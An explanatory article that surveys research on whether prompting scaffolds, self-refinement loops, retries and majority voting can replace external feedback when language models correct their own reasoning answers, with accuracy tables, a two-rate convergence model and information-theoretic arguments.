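# Whether structured reasoning scaffolds supply the external signal needed for LLM self-improvement

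## What are reasoning scaffolds, repeated sampling, retries and external feedback?

A reasoning scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is a prompt template, or a program that calls a language model repeatedly, that imposes steps, formats or roles on the model's reasoning. A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's weights, which are set during training, and its context, which is all the text it has received or produced so far, determine the probability of each next token. A scaffold changes what goes into the context, how many times the model runs, and which outputs the user gets, but it doesn't change the weights.

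When language models are asked to review their own answers, they often fail to improve them without an external signal of whether the answer was right. An external signal is information about a particular answer that comes from outside the model that produced it, such as a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a known solution. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called revision without such a signal intrinsic self-correction and found that it tended to lower accuracy on reasoning problems. Outside verdicts are hard to get or unavailable for much of what people ask of models, while prompting takes little effort, so a scaffold that could replace the verdict would be very useful.

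### One word problem, five treatments

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The correct answer is 9, but a model that had seen only sample questions and their final answers, with no working, replied 27.

Their remedy, chain-of-thought prompting, adds worked reasoning to each sample question. The model imitates the pattern, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 before it answers. The researchers wrote eight such examples and used them for most of their arithmetic tests. The context therefore contains eight problems solved by a person, the user's apple question, and the model's own steps so far. Nothing in it shows whether 9 is right. Writing the steps before the answer does help, though. When the researchers had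 the model print a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or give its reasoning only after the answer, it did about as well as it did without chain-of-thought prompting. They also read 50 wrong solutions from one model and judged 46% of the reasoning chains almost correct, with a minor slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. People hope a second look will catch slips like these.

A plan-first template changes only the instruction. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt with one slot for the problem and one for a trigger sentence, which begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem". For the apples problem, the model might write that it will subtract and then add, and then do so. A second call gives the model its reasoning back and asks for just the number. The context contains the user's question, the model's text,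 and fixed instructions that the researchers wrote before seeing the problem. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the new trigger raised the accuracy of a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 56.4% with plain "Let's think step by step" to 58.2%.

Self-consistency keeps the chain-of-thought prompt but uses more computation. The program sends the prompt to the model many times with some randomness, extracts the final number from each reply and returns the most frequent one. If 40 runs on the apples question give 9 in 25 cases and 27 in the other 15, the answer is 9. Each run has the same context as a single chain because it includes no text from the other runs. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used 40 samples per question to raise the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, without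 labels or a judge of correctness.

Majority voting is the best-known form of repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times independently and choosing among the answers. A vote needs answers that a program can match, so it suits numerical answers better than essays. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote selects that mistake. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model gave that solution, adjusted for length, accuracy hardly changed (74.1%). The model rated its right and wrong solutions as about equally likely.

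Self-refinement shows the model its earlier attempt. The model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, in a loop. The classic version is Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced in *Self-Refine* (2023). It uses one model, M, and three prompts. With x for the question, y for a draft, fb for a piece of feedback and ‖ for "followed by", the loop runs as follows:

1. Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x).
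2. Criticise the current draft: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t).
3. Stop if the feedback contains a stopping mark or the loop has reached its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.
4. Otherwise rewrite, with the whole history in view: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t). Then return to step 2.

By the second rewrite, the context contains the question, every draft and every criticism. People supplied the question and the sample criticisms in the prompts, and the model wrote the rest. For a draft answer of 27, the model might generate the criticism that using up apples should lower the count, or it might generate approval. On mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the loop raised scores by only 0 to 0.2 points across three models. On six other tasks, such as dialogue, code readability and writing sentences that must include a list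 of given words, the gains ranged from 3.6 to 49.2 points. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain on mathematics rose to five points or more.

Self-Refine returns its last draft even if an earlier one was better. Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SCREWS* that revision can make a correct answer wrong, and they added a selection step that lets the model keep the earlier answer. An outside signal could therefore inform both the decision to revise and the choice of which version to keep.

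A retry prompt tells the model to try again without diagnosing what went wrong. For example, a program compares the model's 27 with an answer key, finds a mismatch, and adds a retry prompt to the context below the question and the old attempt. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), the prompt is "Let's try again", and the model receives it only after wrong answers. The prompt therefore indicates that the last answer was wrong, even though it contains nothing about the apples. If the program sends the same line after every answer, it gives no such signal, and the method is intrinsic self-correction with a very short prompt. Any comparison between scaffolds and "just try again" thus depends on how the program decides when to send the line.

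Retry loops have since become standard. *ContraPrompt* (2026) reports that models corrected 20–37% of their first failures on four benchmarks when they retried with minimal feedback. Some of that recovery is presumably luck, since sampling again fixes some failures even without feedback.

A verifier is whatever judges whether an answer is correct. It may be the model itself, another model or a program. A verifier with access to the true answer, like the one with the apple key, is called an oracle. Oracles are used in experiments because, as Huang and colleagues remark, someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model. In practice, the verifier has to judge answers without the key, which is feasible where a computer can run code or check a proof and much harder where it can't.

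The treatments also use different amounts of compute. A loop that drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it twice, makes five calls to the model. Sampling five independent answers and taking a vote would use about the same amount of compute or less, because the loop's context keeps growing. An equal-compute comparison accounts for this by comparing each method with repeated sampling that uses the same number of tokens.

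### Reflexion, and where its verdicts came from

Reflexion joins a retry to written self-criticism. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, split the work among an Actor, an Evaluator and a Self-Reflection model:

1. The Actor attempts the task.
2. The Evaluator scores the attempt, often as a plain pass or fail.
3. After a fail, the Self-Reflection model reads the attempt and the score, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently.
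4. The program stores the note in a memory that keeps the latest one to three, and the Actor starts again with those notes in its context. The loop ends when the Evaluator passes an attempt or the program gives up.

For the apple problem, the model might write a note to subtract the lunch apples from the total. The fail verdict that prompted the note can come from outside the model, and in the original experiments its source depended on the task. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the program graded each attempt against the true answer. In AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, the Evaluator was either an LLM or a simple rule that flagged an agent for repeating itself or taking more than 30 actions. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes the question-answering result as using oracle feedback, which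 no real application would have, and the game and code results as using feedback from external tools.

For the code tasks, the model wrote up to six unit tests, short checks that a function returns the right output for a given input, and the scaffold then ran the candidate code against them. The test results were an external signal, but a fallible one because the model had written the tests. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

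The Reflexion researchers also tested parts of the loop separately on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and full Reflexion solved 68%. The score was 60% when they kept the tests but removed the written reflections, and 52% when they kept the reflections but removed the tests. These figures are rough, since a difference of eight points is only four problems. Their explanation for the drop to 52% is still plausible: without test results, the agent could not tell when its code was already right and kept editing it.

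### Three kinds of scaffold

In current engineering, "scaffold" and "harness" cover far more than these loops. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which counts everything except the model as part of the harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, find no settled definition, and note that some writers use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes the run. They list eight components, including memory and verification. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition that requires a loop, tools, active context management, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Neither a plan-first template nor Self-Refine would meet this definition, since neither gives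 the model tools for acting on an environment.

To assess whether these methods supply an external signal, it is useful to divide them by where information can enter. The simplest scaffold is a fixed template, such as the plan-first prompt. Its author wrote it before seeing the problem, so it cannot contain feedback on any particular answer. If it helps, it does so by changing how the model uses the information it already has.

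Other scaffolds are programs that call the model many times and pass drafts, plans or notes from one call to the next. Examples include Self-Refine and, more recently, Test-time Recursive Thinking, in which each new attempt draws on accumulated knowledge, a strategy chosen for that attempt and checks that the model generates itself. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this self-improvement without external feedback. They report that open-source models scored 100% on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, and that closed models gained 10.4 to 14.8 points on the hardest problems of a coding benchmark. Self-consistency is a borderline case, because all it keeps between calls is a tally of answers.

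Finally, a program may also contain an outside check, as Reflexion does when it is used on code. The scaffold in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) has one too. It searches for proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts or rejects each candidate, and uses the checker's responses to decide when to branch, break the problem up or stop.

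These categories can be hard to separate. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines 72 scaffolds that AI systems built for other models. Forced chains of thought were common, while voting, verification passes and deterministic solvers appeared in only a minority. A deterministic solver is ordinary code that works out the answer. On the apple problem it would compute 23 − 20 + 6, so the answer would come from the calculation rather than from structured reasoning. Coding agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another. The harness evidently matters, but the gap cannot be credited to structure alone because harnesses may also differ in tools, checks and computation.

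### A better answer and a better model

After a Self-Refine loop finishes the apples question, the model is unchanged when it gets the next one. Lasting self-improvement is a gain that persists in the model's weights, in stored prompts or in memory. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, describing self-improvement as "not a one-off refinement" but a cycle in which each round builds on the last. Its definition allows outside verifiers as long as no person has to keep correcting the model, so a "self-improving" system can still rely on an external signal at every step.

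Several methods turn retries into lasting gains. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), an external verifier identifies failures, the model writes a reflection and tries again, and training then teaches it to write reflections that lead to success. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* reports that training on bare retry prompts raised accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. *ContraPrompt* does not change the model's weights. It compares each failed attempt with the successful retry on the same problem and distils the difference into rules for future prompts. Reflexion is a marginal case because its notes carry over from one trial to the next but concern a single task.

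### What would count as a yes

A scaffold could serve the purpose of an external signal even if it receives no outside information about a particular answer. People who build self-correction loops often assume that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. For example, suppose a cook has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answers 9 can check this by subtracting the 6 apples bought and adding back the 20 used, which gives the original 23. An answer of 27 would give 41. This check separates the right answer from the wrong one without outside information, provided the model carries it out correctly and acts on the result.

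A scaffold must do more than improve on the first draft to show that it supplies the external signal. Kamoi and colleagues insist that the first draft be the best the model can produce with the same information, since otherwise the loop may only be correcting for a poor prompt. The scaffold should also beat both repeated sampling with the same compute and a retry prompt that doesn't say whether the answer was right. If it really substitutes for the signal, it should achieve a good part of the gain that the same loop gets from an oracle's correct verdicts.

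This test suits programs that keep state but have no outside check. A fixed template can pass it only in a weaker sense, by getting the model to make a check it would otherwise have skipped. A program with an outside check already has the signal, so the open question is whether structure adds anything to it. An experiment can settle this by holding the feedback constant and varying the scaffold. To support a claim of lasting self-improvement, the gain must also appear on new questions after the loop has stopped.

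## Why is an external signal thought to be necessary?

The claim that models need outside help to correct themselves comes mainly from experiments that Huang and colleagues ran in 2023. Earlier work had reported large gains when a model reviewed its own answers. Kim, Baldi and McAleer, for instance, reported improvements of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. But their program used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers and could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

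Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without an external signal. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using its own feedback, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
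| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when self-correction used the answer key and fell when it did not. The GPT-4 samples were small (200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA), so some of the differences come from only a few answers. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to explain this way. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them.

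They also tested how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Suppose a program still checks answers against the key but replaces the model's revisions with random guesses among the untried options. Two guesses cover half of the four remaining options, so they fix half of the errors on average. This raises GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its work, and GPT-4's to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached by review. Four guesses bring either model to 100%.

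*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out what GPT-4's totals on GSM8K imply about individual answers. Without the answer key, one round of review cut the number of right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. The totals don't show how many of the nine wrong answers the model corrected in that round, so it spoiled between eight and 17 right ones. With the key, the number of right answers rose to 195, which means the model corrected four answers and spoiled none.

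Huang and colleagues explain the losses intuitively. If the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can do with that prompt. An instruction to find problems adds no information about the question, and it may pull the model away from a good answer.

When the second prompt does add something, putting it in the first prompt may produce the same gain. One of Self-Refine's successes was on a task that asks for text containing 20 to 30 given words, scored by the share of words included. Madaan and colleagues reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0%, and Huang and colleagues got a rise from 53.0% to 61.1% when they repeated the experiment. However, the original first prompt never explicitly told the model to use all the words, while the feedback prompt told it to look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues wrote a casual first prompt that asked for "\*ALL\*"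 of them. It scored 81.8% with one call, and running the seven-call Self-Refine procedure on those answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Where correction has worked

Kamoi and colleagues found the same two flaws across the wider literature. Some studies used the correct answers during self-correction. Others used weak prompts for the first answer, including worked examples with wrong labels, and gave the model proper instructions only for the revision. Excluding these studies, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers improved good first answers on general tasks.

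Correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as from a program that runs code. It also worked after researchers trained models to criticise or revise, though many of those projects needed more than 100,000 training examples.

The remaining successes came from tasks where checking is much easier than solving. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers, anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues regard these tasks as close to having an oracle. This exception matters a good deal for scaffolds, because a program can force a model to split an answer into small checks.

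According to their survey, the bottleneck is producing the feedback. Models can usually revise well given reliable criticism, but they struggle to criticize their own answers reliably.

### Two rates and a limit

Whether a loop helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, gave each tendency a number. The Confidence Level, CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after revision. The Critique Score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If a is the accuracy before a round of revision, the accuracy after it is

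a′ = a·CL + (1 − a)·CS.

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that are corrected. For a single round, the formula is true by definition. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict accuracy over many rounds by assuming that CL and CS stay the same from round to round.

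Accuracy stops moving when a′ = a. Solving a = a·CL + (1 − a)·CS for a gives the resting point:

a\* = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Subtracting a\* from both sides of the first equation gives a′ − a\* = (CL − CS)(a − a\*), so each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by CL − CS. A model is normally more likely to give the right answer if its previous answer was right, so CL − CS lies between 0 and 1 and the distance shrinks. After t rounds, accuracy is a\* + (CL − CS)^t (a₀ − a\*), where a₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. Accuracy therefore approaches a\* regardless of a₀.

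Suppose that in each round of revision a model keeps 95% of its right answers (CL = 0.95) and repairs 10% of its wrong ones (CS = 0.10). Its accuracy then approaches a limit of 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. If it first answers 300 of 400 questions correctly, its accuracy is 0.75. One round spoils 15 right answers and repairs 10 wrong ones, so accuracy drops to 0.7375, and after five rounds it is about 0.70. If the model instead starts with 220 right answers, or 0.55, one round spoils 11 and repairs 18. Accuracy rises to 0.5675, and after five rounds it is about 0.61. The model is equally good at revising in both cases, so one research group could correctly report that self-correction works and another that it fails.

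A round helps only if repairs outnumber losses, which means (1 − a)·CS > a·(1 − CL). Rearranged, the condition is

CS / (1 − CL) > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side grows quickly with accuracy. As Reitich points out, it is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. If a model is right 95% of the time and revision makes 5% of its right answers wrong, it must correct 95% of its errors to keep its accuracy from falling.

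The formula also explains why the answer key was so powerful. A loop that stops on right answers has CL = 1, and the limit becomes 1 for any CS above zero. With CS still at 0.10, a model that starts at 0.75 reaches about 0.85 after five rounds, where the loop without a key fell to 0.70. Its criticism hasn't improved at all. (A limit of 100% does assume that the model has some chance of repairing every question. If it will never solve some of them, accuracy stops short.)

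An external signal can help by keeping the model from changing right answers, which raises CL, or by showing what is wrong with wrong ones, which raises CS. A scaffold that could bring CL close to 1 without outside information would provide much of the benefit of being told which answers are right.

### Does the model describe real systems?

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues measured both rates by asking models the same question again with their first answer in view. These are some of their results on GSM8K, in percent. The last column is the limit that the formula gives for their rates.

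| Model | First answer | CL | CS | After one revision | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 84.0 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo changes a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B does, but its accuracy still falls because it starts with so many more right answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests a further reason, the "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to repair. The GSM8K figures don't show this pattern cleanly. Qwen-Max started at 96.1% and repaired only 11.5% of its errors, but Llama3-70B started at 90.7% and repaired 48.1%.

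In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues tested the prediction by estimating the rates from a single revision and comparing the resulting curve with five real rounds. The two matched closely on a selection of pairings from eight models and eight datasets. When the researchers set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. They conclude that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the accuracy limits they measured were not very high.

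That is a strong conclusion to draw from these experiments. The researchers judged the fit by plotting the curves together, most of the models were small, and the paper leaves multi-step reasoning tasks and external feedback for later work. The model also saw only its latest answer in each round, whereas loops such as Self-Refine show it the whole history. In theory, CS should fall from round to round, because the easiest errors are fixed first and the harder ones remain. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B, but Reitich found that rates pooled over easy and hard arithmetic problems can mispredict the result when the mix of problems changes.

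CL and CS also change with the prompt, so a scaffold can alter them. In the 2024 experiments, prompting Llama3-8B to look for errors raised CS on GSM8K from 44.9% to 47.9% but cut CL from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, one revision with this prompt would lower accuracy from 71.0% to about 69%, whereas simply asking again had raised it to 78.1%. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect, raising CL to 93.5% and lowering CS to 32.9%. Worked examples in the prompt produced the same trade-off. Training on questions paired with right and wrong first answers improved both rates.

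### Self-correction as a control problem

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), reach the same break-even condition using ideas from engineering. A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, measures a system and adjusts it. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model is both the controller and the system, so the two are likely to share faults. Liu and Meng's Error Correction Rate (ECR), the rate of repairs, is the same as CS, and their Error Introduction Rate (EIR) is 1 − CL. Their rule is to keep revising only while ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc), where Acc is the current accuracy.

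Seven models were tested on GSM8K, a harder mathematics set called MATH, and StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of inference. The models that avoided losing accuracy were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among those that lost accuracy.

Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, the EIR fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (One round with an EIR of 2% can lower the score by at most two points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.) Models whose EIR was already below the 0.5% threshold hardly changed. This is good evidence that a fixed instruction can stop a loop from doing harm, but much weaker evidence that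 it can make a loop useful. Liu and Meng suspect that raising the ECR takes training.

The 0.5% EIR threshold probably reflects the choice of models and tests. At an accuracy of 0.95, a model that spoils 0.5% of its right answers has to repair 9.5% of its errors to break even, which is demanding but possible. At an accuracy of 0.35, it could spoil far more right answers and still improve its overall accuracy.

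### Evidence that models can correct themselves

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from CorrectBench, a benchmark presented by Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* It compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averages the results over several models. Self-Refine raised accuracy on MATH from 75.1% to 81.8%, and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its own draft, also raised accuracy on both.

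The results varied a lot between methods. Reflexion without its external tools lowered scores on five of the six datasets where Tie and colleagues tested it, including a drop of 18.8 points on GSM8K. Averaged over all four intrinsic methods, scores rose by 10.8 points on GPQA and 0.1 on MATH but fell by 1.8 on GSM8K. Without Reflexion, the average gain was about 3.5 points on MATH and 3.9 on GSM8K.

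The large GPQA gain calls for some caution. GPQA questions usually have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. If CorrectBench kept that format, a starting score of 18.6% suggests that the first prompt was failing in some way that had little to do with reasoning. Huang and colleagues and Kamoi and colleagues had warned about this weakness. Plain chain-of-thought prompting was also hard to beat on some tests. It scored 92.0% on GSM8K in a single pass, against 91.7% for Self-Refine, though it did worse than the basic prompt on MATH and GPQA.

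Tie and colleagues also report rates that can be used in the two-rate model. Using Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 31.6% of wrong answers on GPQA and spoiled 8.1% of right ones, which gives an accuracy limit of about 80%. Its first answers were right 32% of the time, so it had a lot to gain. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, the limit is about 82%, and Claude started at 81%. On HotpotQA, the limit is about 89%, and it started at 88%. The comparison is rough, because the answers that Claude revised seem to have come from several models. Still, it suggests that a method can repair a third or more of all errors and leave a strong model's accuracy almost unchanged.

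Reasoning models, trained to work through long chains of thought, had little to gain for a similar reason. DeepSeek-V3, which the benchmark counts among them, began near the top on every dataset and stayed close to its baseline after intrinsic correction. Tie and colleagues think that such models already correct much of their work before giving a first answer. But QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, started much lower on several datasets and improved on most of them.

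Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by choosing tasks according to how easy they are to check. Their clearest case is SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only takes substitution. All five models improved significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, as it kept every right answer and corrected about 74% of the wrong ones. Mistral Large changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, twelve times Liu and Meng's limit, but its accuracy still rose from 34.6% to 65.0% because it started with many errors and corrected half of them.

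The results were very different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, although in that test the models also wrote an explicit critique before revising. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 23% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, which was not a significant change. A model that abandons three-quarters of its right answers was probably guessing both when it first answered and when it revised.

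Stav and colleagues showed that a model can improve its answers by a wide margin without outside information when it can check them. However, they compared each revised answer with a single first answer and didn't test repeated sampling, so their results can't show that revision was the best use of the extra computation.

### What "necessary" can mean

In the two-rate model, intrinsic self-correction works whenever CS/(1 − CL) is greater than a/(1 − a), and it clearly works on SAT. Claims that models "cannot" correct themselves are best read as claims about particular models, prompts and tasks. Huang and colleagues ended their title with "Yet" and wrote that they didn't intend an outright dismissal.

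Outside information isn't sufficient either. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 solutions to 500 arithmetic problems worked by a weaker model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Outside information has to be reliable to help, and the better the model already is, the more reliable the information has to be.

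An external signal is close to necessary for getting every answer right. A revision loop that sometimes changes right answers to wrong ones levels off below 100% accuracy, however many rounds it runs, and the surest way to prevent those changes is a check that reliably identifies right answers. For smaller improvements, an external signal is often needed but not always. The need is greatest when a capable model works on problems that are as hard to check as to solve, because it has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose. The need is smallest when the first answers are poor and checking is easy.

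A scaffold with no outside check has to get better at either fixing wrong answers or keeping right ones, without getting as much worse at the other. Prompts that pushed Llama3-8B to be more critical or more confident mostly improved one and worsened the other. Liu and Meng's verify-first instruction did better because it removed the damage done by revision, but GPT-4o-mini still ended only 0.2 points above its first answers.

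## Can a prompt that is the same for every problem tell the model anything new?

Liu and Meng gave GPT-4o-mini the same verify-first instruction on every question, so the instruction couldn't contain a hint about any particular answer. Information theory offers an exact way to put this. Let X be a problem and Y its answer. The uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known is the entropy H(Y|X), measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information that a template T adds is the amount by which it reduces that uncertainty:

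I(Y;T|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,T).

If someone chose the template without access to the answer, learning the template does not change the probabilities of the possible answers, so the two entropies are equal and I(Y;T|X) = 0.

A verdict on the model's answer gives the model more information than a fixed prompt does. Suppose a question has four options that look equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The model picks one, and a program reports whether it is right.

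- With probability 1/4 the guess is right, and no uncertainty remains.
- With probability 3/4 the guess is wrong. Three options remain, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

The average remaining uncertainty is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the verdict supplied about 0.81 bits. If the model keeps guessing until it is right, a second verdict adds 0.69 bits on average and a third adds 0.50, bringing the total to the full two bits. This is why random guessing reached 100% accuracy when Huang and colleagues checked the guesses against the answer key.

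A fixed template adds no information about the answer, and neither does a program that calls the model many times without an outside check. The model computes its drafts and criticisms from the problem, its weights and some random numbers, so they can't contain information about the answer that those inputs didn't already contain. The general rule, called the data processing inequality, is that processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses this rule to argue against expecting runaway self-improvement, but concedes that it "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method".

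A model can be well below such a ceiling. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model's training on its own outputs as reprocessing information. Even so, in their test run, a small model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose until the fourth round and declined later.

### When the problem already fixes the answer

In mathematics, the information argument can't separate scaffolds from external signals, because the problem already determines the answer. Anyone who can subtract and add will get 9 from the cafeteria problem, for example. For a reasoner with unlimited computing power, knowing the problem X leaves no uncertainty about the answer Y, so H(Y|X) = 0. By this measure, a template adds zero bits, but so does the answer key, which is an external signal.

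The 0.81-bit calculation avoided this problem because it assumed a model that found four options equally likely. Those probabilities reflected what the model had managed to work out. Such a model lacks computation, and a better reasoner given the same question might have had no doubt. But some questions of fact, such as "Who won last night's match?", don't determine their own answers. If the result isn't in the model's weights either, planning and checking won't produce it.

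Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, gives a more careful version of the argument, aimed at models that evaluate their own answers. Let C be whether the answer is correct, G the answer itself, S the score that the model gives it, and Z the blind spots that affect the model both when it answers and when it evaluates. Brilliant assumes that once G and Z are known, the score has no further connection to whether the answer is correct. It follows that

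I(C;S|G) ≤ I(C;Z|G),

so the score can't contain more information about correctness than the blind spots do. A similar bound applies to any number of rounds of self-criticism.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends largely on the assumption. The evaluator sees both the problem and the answer, and Brilliant acknowledges that the evaluator could in principle use the problem to test the answer. Counting back from 9 apples to the original 23 is such a test. Brilliant also points out that the bound implies weak self-evaluation only if the right-hand side is small, but doesn't establish that it is small for real models.

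### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that takes limited computation into account. It starts with the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the message is close to useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

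Their definition therefore names the reader. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes some input x and gives probabilities to the possible answers. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

The usable information in X is the drop in uncertainty compared with having no input (written ∅):

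I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's ordinary measure. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as it does in decryption.

A predictor that can do only one addition or subtraction can't finish a problem like 23 − 20 + 6. If it rates four answers as equally likely whether or not it sees the problem, its uncertainty is two bits either way, so the usable information in the problem is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If an earlier step rewrites the problem as 3 + 6, the predictor gives 9 with certainty, and the usable information rises to two bits without anyone consulting the answer key. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that processing of this kind "can only make existing information more usable".

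A fixed template on its own still contains no usable information about the answer, since Xu and colleagues prove that this is true of anything independent of the answer. But it can get the model to write intermediate steps that depend on the problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one variable adds beyond another. By that measure, the intermediate steps can add information beyond the problem statement, even when they add none by Shannon's measure.

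Templates can also help by stating the task more clearly. The definition uses the best predictor in V, but a real model with a careless prompt may perform far below its best. A clearer prompt brings it closer, as when Huang and colleagues asked for all the words.

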